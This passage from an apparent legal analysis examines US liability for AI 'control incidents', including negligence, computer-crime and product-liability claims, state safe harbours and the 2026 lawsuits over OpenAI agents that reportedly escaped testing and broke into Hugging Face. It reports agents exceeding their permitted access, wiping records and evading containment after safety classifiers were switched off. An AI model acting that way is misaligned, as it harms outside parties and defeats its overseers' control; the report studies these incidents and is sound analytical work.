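If the gateway works only half as well, it cuts the chance from 1.0% to 0.7%. The expected saving is 0.003 × $500 million, or $1.5 million, which is less than the cost, so the developer's decision looks defensible. The saving equals the cost when the reduction is 0.4 percentage points. Experts could easily disagree by more than that, because nobody has a long record of how often agents escape or how well gateways stop them.

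Evidence about both numbers is starting to appear. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A claimant could use that figure to argue that escapes are common, though it does not show how many caused losses. On severity, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's November filing for its stock market listing, in which Anthropic warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. A developer that has told investors this would find it awkward to argue in court that L is small.

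The loss in the formula includes harm to outsiders. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls the costs that a laboratory's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality". A developer that set its security budget by its own likely losses alone could reject the gateway as too expensive when the formula would require it.

Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and a judge may never mention the formula to them. The formula is still useful for identifying which facts the two sides will dispute. The Key Practices support considering a gateway, but they do not give values for B, P or L.

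### Does it help that nobody instructed the agent?

The word "uninstructed" in the agencies' definition of a control incident does little to help a developer defend a negligence claim. The claimant complains that the developer failed to prevent the action, and a developer can fail to prevent something it never ordered. A driver who parks on a hill without the handbrake on is responsible for the damage even though he did not want the car to roll.

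Classifying an event as a control incident could even hurt the developer. Defendants often try to blame an outsider, such as a hacker, whose deliberate act came between their mistake and the loss. OpenAI is making a similar argument in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In a control incident no attacker directed the agent, so a developer that has used that label has largely given up the argument that an outsider was to blame.

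The developer also cannot easily treat the AI agent as a disobedient employee. An employer is sometimes not liable for an employee who abandons the job to pursue his own business, but an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which puts them in the same position as tools.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute covers deployers because it applies to those who use AI. In July, Rutherford (2026) warned in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* that any organisation running an agent with access to outside systems might have a legal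 problem it did not know about.

AB 316 stops a developer from arguing "the AI did it, so we are not responsible", but leaves the rest of the law as it was. The claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can therefore still argue that no reasonable company would have expected what happened. The two arguments can be hard to tell apart in practice, and courts will have to decide when evidence of an agent's unpredictability amounts to the forbidden defence.

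### Computer-crime and product-liability claims

The lack of an instruction helps a defendant much more when the law requires intent or knowledge, as the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) usually does. Mondaq's article points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, and suggests that negligence may fit better because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety classifiers and ran the models in an environment that failed to contain them. The CFAA lets some victims sue for compensation, but it expressly rules out suits for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a claimant cannot use it to bring what is really a negligence case.

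California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. LASST relies on this section and AB 316. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards.

Knowledge will probably be the hardest part to prove. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not attribute the agents' knowledge to the company. OpenAI may have known by early July that agents had compromised one of its internal tools, but it maintains that it did not know they were entering Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, days later. If the court accepts that account, LASST's claim under section 502 would be weaker, but a negligence claim would be stronger, because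 a developer that did not notice hundreds of agents attacking another company was probably not monitoring them carefully.

A claimant may not have to prove carelessness under product liability, because a company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable for the injuries the product causes. But the rule applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and a model that escapes from an internal test is not yet on sale. Product liability therefore fits the summer's incidents less well than it would fit a case involving an agent that a customer had bought and put to work.

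Courts have begun to accept that AI software can be a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the maker of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide, but only where the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

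In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. According to the National Law Review, developers will probably answer that nobody can trace a model's output to a particular piece of programming, so there is no specific design choice to criticise. That answer is more persuasive for what a chatbot writes than for what an agent can do, because the permissions on an agent's account are an ordinary design choice. A claimant could cite the Key Practices' advice on limited access as an example of a safer one.

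Axios reports that, from December 2026, an EU product-liability directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

Some writers want strict liability for the tests themselves. American courts already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where a serious risk remains however careful people are. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for extending it to advanced AI. Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. If a court did impose it, the Key Practices would matter less, because following all ten would not be a defence.

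### Losses that are only financial

A claimant who proves carelessness may still recover nothing if the only harm is financial. Under the economic loss rule, negligence law generally compensates people for injury, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them, but not for financial loss alone. One purpose of the rule is to stop a single accident from leading to claims by everyone who lost business because of it.

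A leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local shops lost their customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the shops could not recover their lost income in negligence, even though the gas company could easily have foreseen the loss.

This is a serious obstacle for victims of a control incident. A company that an agent has hacked will typically pay for an investigation, replace its passwords and perhaps lose customers. None of these losses involves an injury, and it is uncertain whether damaged data count as damaged property. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not "tangible property" under an insurance policy. The parts supplier whose order records the agent wiped would have to persuade a court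 to treat data as property in a negligence case, or show that the agent had also damaged equipment.

There are exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees to sue over a data breach because their employer had required them to hand over personal information and so had a duty to protect it. A developer normally has no such relationship with a stranger whose server its agent enters. The stranger could argue instead that, unlike the shops in the gas case, it was the direct target, so allowing its claim would not open the way to thousands of others. The distinction seems reasonable, but no court appears to have applied it to an AI agent.

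California's computer-crime statute, Section 502 of the Penal Code, avoids the economic loss rule because it lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But it applies only if the defendant acted knowingly. If the developer was merely careless, the victim may therefore be unable to recover that cost under the statute, and the economic loss rule may also bar a negligence claim for it.

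### Lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant to bring these questions before a court, but Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue over the breach. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, gave this as a reason for going ahead with the nonprofit's own case. At least three suits have followed the summer's incidents, all in San Francisco Superior Court.

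| Filed in 2026 | Claimant | Defendants | Legal basis | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | LASST | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on the computer-crime law | An order against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents |
| 12 November | Four advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | An order halting further development |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and surrender of profits |

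California's Unfair Competition Law lets a claimant base a case on a business practice that breaks some other law. This helps LASST because only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue under section 502 itself. However, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law cannot get damages and must show that it lost money or property of its own. As evidence of its loss, LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST has some chance of being allowed to continue. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

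The November suit by the four groups is much more ambitious. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the claimants as online safety and consumer advocacy organisations that want the five companies to stop further development. They list many incidents besides the one involving Hugging Face, including an agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and another's use of paywalled vote count data from Georgia. They argue that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. If a court agreed, a developer could not easily rely on having followed the Key Practices, since these are based on the assumption that careful organisations can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

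The attorney general's case is closest in substance to a negligence claim. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, and the state does not have to prove that any particular person lost money. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Since *The T.J. Hooper*, showing that the rest of the industry has the same problem has not been a complete answer to a charge of carelessness, though evidence that no laboratory has solved it could help to show that no reasonable precaution would have worked.

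According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC confirmed in late September that it was investigating possible harm to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, shows that the states in his coalition already blame OpenAI for failing to test its technology responsibly.

Florida is suing OpenAI for negligence and strict liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) dates the suit to 1 June. The suit is about ChatGPT and began before the Hugging Face intrusion. But on 28 September the state asked for a temporary order blocking OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, so the case may also come to involve how the company tests its models.

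These suits could give the Key Practices legal effect without any finding of negligence. If California wins or settles, the court's order will have to specify what OpenAI must change, and the state could copy measures from the agencies' list, such as monitored gateways or checks before a restart. OpenAI would then have to follow those measures or risk being held in contempt of court, but they would remain voluntary for every other developer.

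## Does following the practices protect a company from liability?

A company can follow all ten Key Practices and still lose a lawsuit over a control incident. In the guidance's introduction and audience statement, NIST, NSA and CISA do not promise adopters immunity or a certificate, or say that a court should presume an adopter was careful. NSA describes only practical benefits in its press release, such as being "better postured" to plan for incidents and contain them.

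The agencies could not have offered much more, because protection from state negligence claims has to come from Congress or a state legislature. Congress provided some protection in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which encourages companies to sell anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the Act caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. But the seller must first apply and give the department evidence that the product works. The Key Practices have no such application process, so a court would have no official finding of compliance to rely on.

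### Compliance as evidence

Compliance can still help in a negligence case, where the jury decides whether the developer met the standard of care. Suppose the developer in the parts supplier example had installed the monitored gateway and allowed traffic only to approved destinations, but the agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an approved tool and wiped the supplier's order records. The developer can say that it did what three expert agencies recommended. The supplier then has to identify a further precaution and explain why a reasonable company would have taken it when the agencies had not suggested it.

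Compliance can also help a company defend against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In most states, a claimant must prove something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a danger. Dated records of drills, red-team exercises and repairs give a developer good evidence that it did not disregard the danger.

However, a jury can usually find a company negligent even if it obeyed a binding safety regulation, and following advice can hardly protect it more than that. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a jury had ordered a company to pay $10 million in punitive damages over plutonium contamination, though the company said it had largely complied with federal nuclear rules. The Supreme Court held that federal regulation of nuclear safety did not rule out such an award.

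Compliance also has to involve the precaution in dispute, so well-run drills do not excuse an unmonitored network connection. Because the agencies attached "where possible" to some items, two developers with very different security could both claim to comply, and a jury would want to know what each had done. Techniques will also change, so a developer still relying on version 1.0 several years from now might look careless.

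### State cybersecurity safe harbours

Some state legislatures have given companies much stronger protection for complying with cybersecurity standards. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) surveys laws in nine states that limit companies' liability after a cybersecurity incident. Some create an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the company proves that it met the statute's conditions, even if the claimant's allegations are true. Others bar class actions or restrict damages. The firm notes that none of these laws stops a claimant from suing.

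The cybersecurity laws of Ohio, Utah and Connecticut refer to NIST documents. Texas's AI law does too, though the defence it provides works differently.

| | What a company must follow | Claims covered | Protection | Do the Key Practices qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | A written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | Tort claims over data breaches | Complete defence | No |
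| Utah | A written programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework or meets the statute's own description of a reasonable one | Claims over a breach of the company's own system | Complete defence | Not as a framework, but they could inform a programme |
| Connecticut | A written programme that conforms to a listed framework | Tort claims over data breaches | No punitive damages | No |
| Texas AI law | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework, with an internal review that finds the violation | The attorney general's actions under that law | Complete defence | Arguable, but unlikely |

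### Ohio's defence, clause by clause

Suppose an agent being tested enters a hospital's network and copies patients' records to the developer's servers. Patients sue the developer for negligence in Ohio. The developer has a written security programme based on the Key Practices and relies on the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*.

The defence is open to a "covered entity", which includes any business that maintains or processes personal information (1354.01(B)). A developer with customer accounts would qualify.

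**The type of claim (1354.02(D)).** The defence covers only tort claims alleging that a failure to implement "reasonable information security controls" resulted in a data breach. The patients are suing in tort, but they could try to avoid the defence by alleging instead that the developer was careless in running a dangerous test at all.

**The type of event (1354.01(C)).** A data breach requires someone to access and acquire data without authority, in a way that creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. The data must be "owned by or licensed to a covered entity". The hospital is a covered entity, so the developer could argue that the hospital's records count. But if the records never left the developer's test logs, the patients might say that they are suing over lost privacy and that nobody was at risk of fraud, which would put their claim outside the defence.

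Under section 1354.02(A) and (B), the developer must have created, maintained and complied with a written programme designed to protect the information concerned, but its programme was designed to keep agents inside a test. It is hard to see how a developer could design safeguards for the records of a hospital it had never dealt with. The legislature was probably thinking of companies that lose data they hold themselves.

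**The framework (1354.03).** The programme must reasonably conform to a framework on the state's list. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (under its older title), SP 800-171, SP 800-53 and several non-NIST standards, along with security rules for regulated industries and for payment cards. The Key Practices are not on the list, and the list has no catch-all for similar frameworks, so the developer's defence fails here even if it satisfies every other clause.

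A company could carry out all ten items in practice 1 and still be far from conforming to the Cybersecurity Framework, because those items refer to only eight of the 106 specific outcomes in version 2.0. This weakens any argument by the developer that following the practices is enough because the agencies built them on the framework and cited its controls throughout. A developer that wants Ohio's protection should adopt the whole framework and treat the Key Practices as a supplement.

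The parts supplier's claim would be outside the statute altogether, because the agent destroyed its order records and took nobody's personal information.

NIST could bring the practices within Ohio's law without any action by the state legislature. When NIST publishes a final revision of a framework listed in the law, companies that rely on that framework have one year to conform to it. If a future edition of the Cybersecurity Framework included measures for AI agents, Ohio companies relying on it would have to adopt those measures to keep their defence. The planned update of SP 800-61 would not have this effect because the law does not list that guide.

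### Utah and Connecticut

Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) covers more types of claim than Ohio's law, which is limited to torts. It also provides separate defences for companies accused of responding badly to a breach or failing to notify the people affected. To use these defences, a company must have had written protocols for response or notification and followed them.

Utah's list of frameworks is shorter. *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021) notes that it includes SP 800-171 and SP 800-53 but leaves out the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Instead of using a listed framework, a company in Utah can run a "reasonable security program" with a coordinator, procedures to detect, prevent and respond to breaches, staff training, risk assessments and regular adjustments. The Key Practices could supply some of these elements. For example, a developer's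 drills and its monitoring of agents would help show that it had working procedures to detect and respond to a breach.

The Act still would not help the developer against claims by the hospital's patients. Its main defence requires a programme in place at the time of a breach "of the person", meaning the company claiming the defence, but here the hospital suffered the breach. The defence would be more useful if an agent leaked the personal data of the developer's own customers.

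A company also loses Utah's protection if it had actual notice of a threat to personal information, did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. A near-miss could easily provide that notice. If engineers stop an agent just before it sends out customer data and then restart it with the same permissions, the company will struggle to use the defence if the agent later sends the data out. A general risk assessment does not count as notice under the Act, so companies do not lose the defence by looking for weaknesses.

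Connecticut offers much less protection than Ohio. Under the Connecticut General Statutes' *Miscellaneous Provisions*, a company whose programme conforms to a listed framework avoids punitive damages in a tort case over a data breach, but it still has to pay compensation. The list resembles Ohio's and leaves out the Key Practices. Companies have six months to conform to a revised framework, half the time Ohio allows.

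Even this protection is narrow, because it does not apply if the security failure resulted from gross negligence or from wilful or wanton conduct. Connecticut courts generally award punitive damages only for reckless, intentional or wanton conduct, so conduct that exposes a company to punitive damages will often also disqualify it from the protection.

A few other states limit liability without requiring a company to follow a framework. According to Crowell & Moring, Nebraska and Tennessee protect private companies from class actions after a cybersecurity event unless the company was at least grossly negligent. The hospital's patients would probably want to sue as a class, so these laws might help a developer more than Ohio's would, but they would not stop the hospital from bringing its own claim.

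### The Texas AI law

A Texas statute specific to AI took effect in January 2026. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging suicide or crime or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Only the attorney general can bring a case, though licensing agencies can impose some follow-up sanctions. A company has 60 days after notice to fix a violation. If it does not, penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus a daily penalty if the violation continues.

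Section 552.105(c) of the law gives everyone a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which a court would accept until the state disproved it. The law refers to NIST elsewhere, but this section does not mention a framework, so a company that has never read a NIST document starts with the same presumption as one that follows them all. Ogletree, a law firm, says instead that compliance with recognised AI risk frameworks may establish the presumption.

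The reference to NIST is in a separate defence, section 552.105(e)(2)(D). To avoid liability under it, a defendant must both discover its violation through an internal review process and substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI. The profile applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

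A court would probably not accept the Key Practices on their own as another recognised framework. That term is broader than Ohio's closed list, and three federal agencies produced the document, which both favour acceptance. But the agencies describe it as a set of practices for incidents, whereas an AI risk management framework normally covers the full range of a system's risks, including bias and privacy. The document is also less than two months old. A company that wants this defence would be safer following the profile.

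The same subsection also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, including red-team testing. Item 1.9 of the Key Practices recommends red-teaming, so a developer that follows it and discovers a violation could qualify for this protection without asking a court to recognise the document as a framework.

In most control incidents, a company would not need the Texas defence. The prohibitions that apply to private companies depend mainly on intent, and an agent's uninstructed action is weak evidence of what its developer intended. Texas also bars the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, which covers most models that escape from a test. The defence, in section 552.105, does not apply to a victim's negligence suit.

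### False claims of compliance

A company that follows the practices without advertising it gains some useful evidence. If a company falsely advertises that it follows them, it can incur liability it would not otherwise have had, even if no agent ever escapes.

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold software to dentists and advertised that the software encrypted patients' data. The FTC alleged that the company knew its method was weaker than the encryption standard NIST recommends, and Henry Schein paid $250,000 to settle in 2016. The case was about the advertising, so the FTC did not need to show that the company had a duty to use NIST's standard.

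The FTC would find it harder to recover money for consumers today. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had most often used to do this in court. A first case about the Key Practices might therefore end with only an order to stop making the claim, although a company that breaks such an order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

Investors can sue as well. SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers infiltrated, had said in a security statement on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Shareholders sued over how the company described its security, and it agreed in 2022 to settle for $26 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later charged the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, with fraud and internal control failures (*Protecting CISOs From the Growing Risk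 of Personal Liability*, New York Law Journal, 2024). In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case but allowed fraud claims over the security statement to continue, focusing on its descriptions of passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

To prove securities fraud, investors generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Internal assessments are often the best evidence of that. If a developer announced that it follows the Key Practices while its own red team was reporting that its agents have no monitored gateway, the red team's report would be such evidence. Securities fraud law also covers shares sold privately, so developers that aren't publicly traded can face this risk too.

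For federal contractors, the False Claims Act is probably the most expensive of the three. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, had to report how well it met SP 800-171. In January 2021 it gave itself a score of 104, close to the maximum of 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was minus 142, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025.

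MORSECORP's contracts required it to follow the standard, but no procurement clause appears to require the Key Practices so far. The Act would therefore matter mainly if a contractor promised in a bid or contract to follow them. The consultant's role is a warning for developers that hire outside auditors, as item 2.4 recommends, because once an auditor reports a gap, the company can no longer say that it believed its earlier claim.

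In California, a large developer's false claim could also breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A specific claim, such as "we route our test agents' traffic through a monitored gateway", is safer than a general one because an engineer can check it each month.

### Have insurers, auditors or developers adopted the practices?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly committed to the Key Practices, and no insurer or auditor appears to have adopted or cited them.

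The closest thing to a commitment from developers is September's White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan. A company that keeps its promises under the accord will do some of what the agencies later recommended, but it has not committed to following their guidance.

The only company that has visibly used the practices is a security vendor, Nozomi Networks. Its *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (2026) matches device inventories, anomaly detection and network visibility to the agencies' recommendations. OT, or operational technology, is the equipment that runs factories and power plants. The document is marketing to potential customers and gives little indication of whether AI developers will adopt the practices.

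Insurers could have more influence, because they can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But they were still working out their approach to AI agents before the agencies published. In August, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that insurers had spent years defining a hack and now faced new questions about agents. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, summarises a September study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, who read the policy documents that insurers file with state regulators. Some insurers exclude AI losses, but most have not stated a position, which leaves them and their customers to argue about coverage after a loss. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, still called AI the cyber insurance industry's "blind spot" in mid-November, four weeks after the Key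 Practices appeared.

If insurers take up the practices, they will probably first ask about them on application forms. A company that answers wrongly could lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication when it applied for coverage. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed.

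The agencies' terminology could also affect a claim under an existing insurance policy. If the policy covers only attacks by outsiders, a company that reports a "control incident" is saying that no outsider directed the agent, and the insurer may refuse to pay. The company should check how its policy defines a covered event before using the term in a notice to its insurer.

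## What legal risks come with recording and disclosing incidents?

A developer that records and reports control incidents as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend will produce evidence that its opponents can usually obtain and use in court. Legal privilege covers some investigations, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some of what a company tells the government. The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A company that instead hides an incident may be liable for harm that a warning would have prevented.

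In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, covers internal messages, agent logs and drafts as well as formal reports. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant suing a company can generally use what its employees wrote about their work as evidence against it.

| Recommended step | What it creates | How an opponent could use it |
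|---|---|---|
| Score severity | A dated judgement of how serious the event was | To show that the company reacted slowly to something it had rated as serious |
| Log near-misses | A history of similar failures | To prove that the company knew of the danger |
| Keep and analyse evidence | Logs and an account of the cause | To prove what the agent did and which control failed |
| Warn affected parties | A statement to a possible claimant | As an admission that the company's agent was involved |
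| Notify government | A statement to a possible investigator | To fix the date by which the company knew |
| Publish lessons | A statement to everyone | As an admission, and to argue that the company gave up privilege |

### Near-miss logs and severity scores

Suppose an agent wipes the parts supplier's order records in March 2027, and the developer's log shows that engineers had stopped agents from leaving the same test environment in January and February. The supplier could use those entries to prove that the developer knew of the danger weeks before the loss. Judges want the earlier events to resemble the one in the lawsuit, but they usually accept a looser resemblance when the claimant is using them to prove knowledge rather than the cause of the harm.

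The near-miss label itself also helps the supplier. NIST, NSA and CISA define the term partly by reasonably foreseeable risk, so an engineer who applies it comes close to conceding in writing that the later incident was foreseeable, which a negligence claimant has to prove. It would be sensible to log the bare facts first and classify the event once somebody has checked them.

A high severity score makes a slow response hard to excuse, while a low score can look like an attempt to play down an event that turned out badly. A company is safer if it wrote its scale in advance and can show that it applied the scale consistently.

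Records of a known danger can also lead to punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable in rear collisions, and the company had sold the car without making inexpensive fixes.

But Ford's difficulty was that it had tested the car and then did not fix the fault. Keeping no log does not protect a developer from liability, because courts in negligence cases also consider what a reasonable company would have known. The entry that creates the most legal risk is one that nobody acted on. If the January entry ends with a repair and a successful retest, the developer can use it as evidence that it took care.

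### Can lawyers keep an investigation private?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' communications with their company's lawyers but held that it does not cover the underlying facts. An engineer could refuse to say what she told the company's lawyer about an escape, but she would still have to answer questions about what the agent did.

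Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives, including consultants, prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than privilege in that an opponent may still obtain factual material if they have a substantial need for it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Lawyers' opinions receive stronger protection.

Two federal rulings on data breaches show how easily a technical report can fall outside both protections. In 2019 a hacker took personal data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant for help with incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant. It had Mandiant report to the lawyers but kept the same services and payment terms. Capital One gave the finished report to about 50 employees, four regulators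 and its accountants.

In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing, and a district judge upheld the order in June. Capital One had expected litigation, but to withhold the report it also had to show that it would not have commissioned a substantially similar one without the prospect of a lawsuit. The existing contract suggested that it would have. The bank had originally classed Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense rather than a legal one, which also counted against it.

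Clark Hill, a law firm, tried to separate its investigations more clearly. In 2017 hackers attacked the firm and published confidential information about a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, who sued. Clark Hill told the court that its usual security vendor had investigated for business reasons, while a consultancy, Duff & Phelps, had worked for the firm's outside lawyers. In January 2021 the judge found little evidence that the business investigation had produced any findings of its own. The Duff & Phelps report contained pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with its leadership, its IT staff and the FBI.

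The judge rejected work-product protection because the firm would have needed such a report anyway. He also rejected attorney-client privilege because Clark Hill had wanted the consultants' cybersecurity expertise, not help understanding its lawyers' advice. He ordered the firm to hand over the report and related material.

Running a separate business investigation can help a company keep its lawyers' investigation confidential, if each one really serves its stated purpose. In a 2015 ruling on Target's data breach, a federal judge protected most of the work of a team that helped the retailer's lawyers, while another team investigated for ordinary business purposes. These rulings do not bind California's courts, where the suits over the summer's incidents are pending, and California's privilege rules differ in detail. Even there, a report that engineers needed anyway might have to be disclosed.

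Suppose a developer has a standing contract with an outside evaluator, as item 2.4 recommends. An agent escapes, and the evaluator works out what happened, recommends repairs and briefs the engineers who will decide whether to restart the test. Adding a lawyer to the contract after the escape would repeat Capital One's mistake. If the developer also sends the evaluator's report to the government, it will have shared the report about as widely as Clark Hill shared its own.

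The developer should assume that claimants will read this evaluator's report, and can ask the evaluator to provide accurate facts and practical recommendations without speculating about who was careless. If the developer's lawyers need technical help for a lawsuit, they can hire a different firm under a new contract that sets different questions and limits who reads the work. Hiring a second firm costs more, and the business review must still be thorough enough to use without the second firm's work. But the agencies recommend outside evaluators because they are independent, and putting the original evaluator under the lawyers' control would weaken that independence.

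A privileged report can lose its protection when a company shows it to officials. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a company gave its lawyers' report on accounting problems to the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors, who agreed to keep it confidential. A California appeals court still held that private claimants could obtain it. A developer following practice 9 should therefore write a separate factual notice that omits the lawyers' analysis.

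### Preserving evidence and making repairs

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a developer's agent has entered a stranger's server, that duty probably begins when the developer finds out. OpenAI had even clearer notice by 3 August, when fifteen state attorneys general asked it to keep its Hugging Face records.

This duty can conflict with the agencies' advice in item 1.2 to use infrastructure for only one test. A developer that automatically destroys each test machine may destroy the best record of what its agent did. It needs to save the logs, instructions, permissions, monitor alerts and exact model version first. Rerunning the test is a poor substitute because the same agent may behave differently.

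Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. A federal judge may then order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge may impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

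Federal Rule of Evidence 407 largely removes the risk that a repair after an incident will be treated as an admission of fault. If a later measure would have made the harm less likely, a claimant may not use it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. For example, if the developer installs a monitored gateway in April, the supplier cannot cite it as proof that working without one in March was careless.

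Rule 407 has exceptions. If the developer argues that a gateway was not feasible, the supplier can use the April installation to show that it was. The rule also does not stop the supplier from obtaining documents about the repair in discovery. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a case about a fire in a logging machine, a federal appeals court distinguished repairs from the analysis that precedes them. A court may therefore admit the root-cause report that recommended the gateway even if it excludes evidence that the developer installed one.

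Repairs after near-misses receive even less protection. The developer made its repair in January, before the supplier's loss in March, so the repair was not a later measure in that lawsuit. Unlike the federal rule, California's version does not apply to strict product liability, as the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

### Is the 2015 information-sharing Act still in force?

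The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire within days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, took effect again on 12 November, and lapsed for several days after 30 January before Congress renewed it through September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the next short-term funding package would move the expiry date to 11 December.

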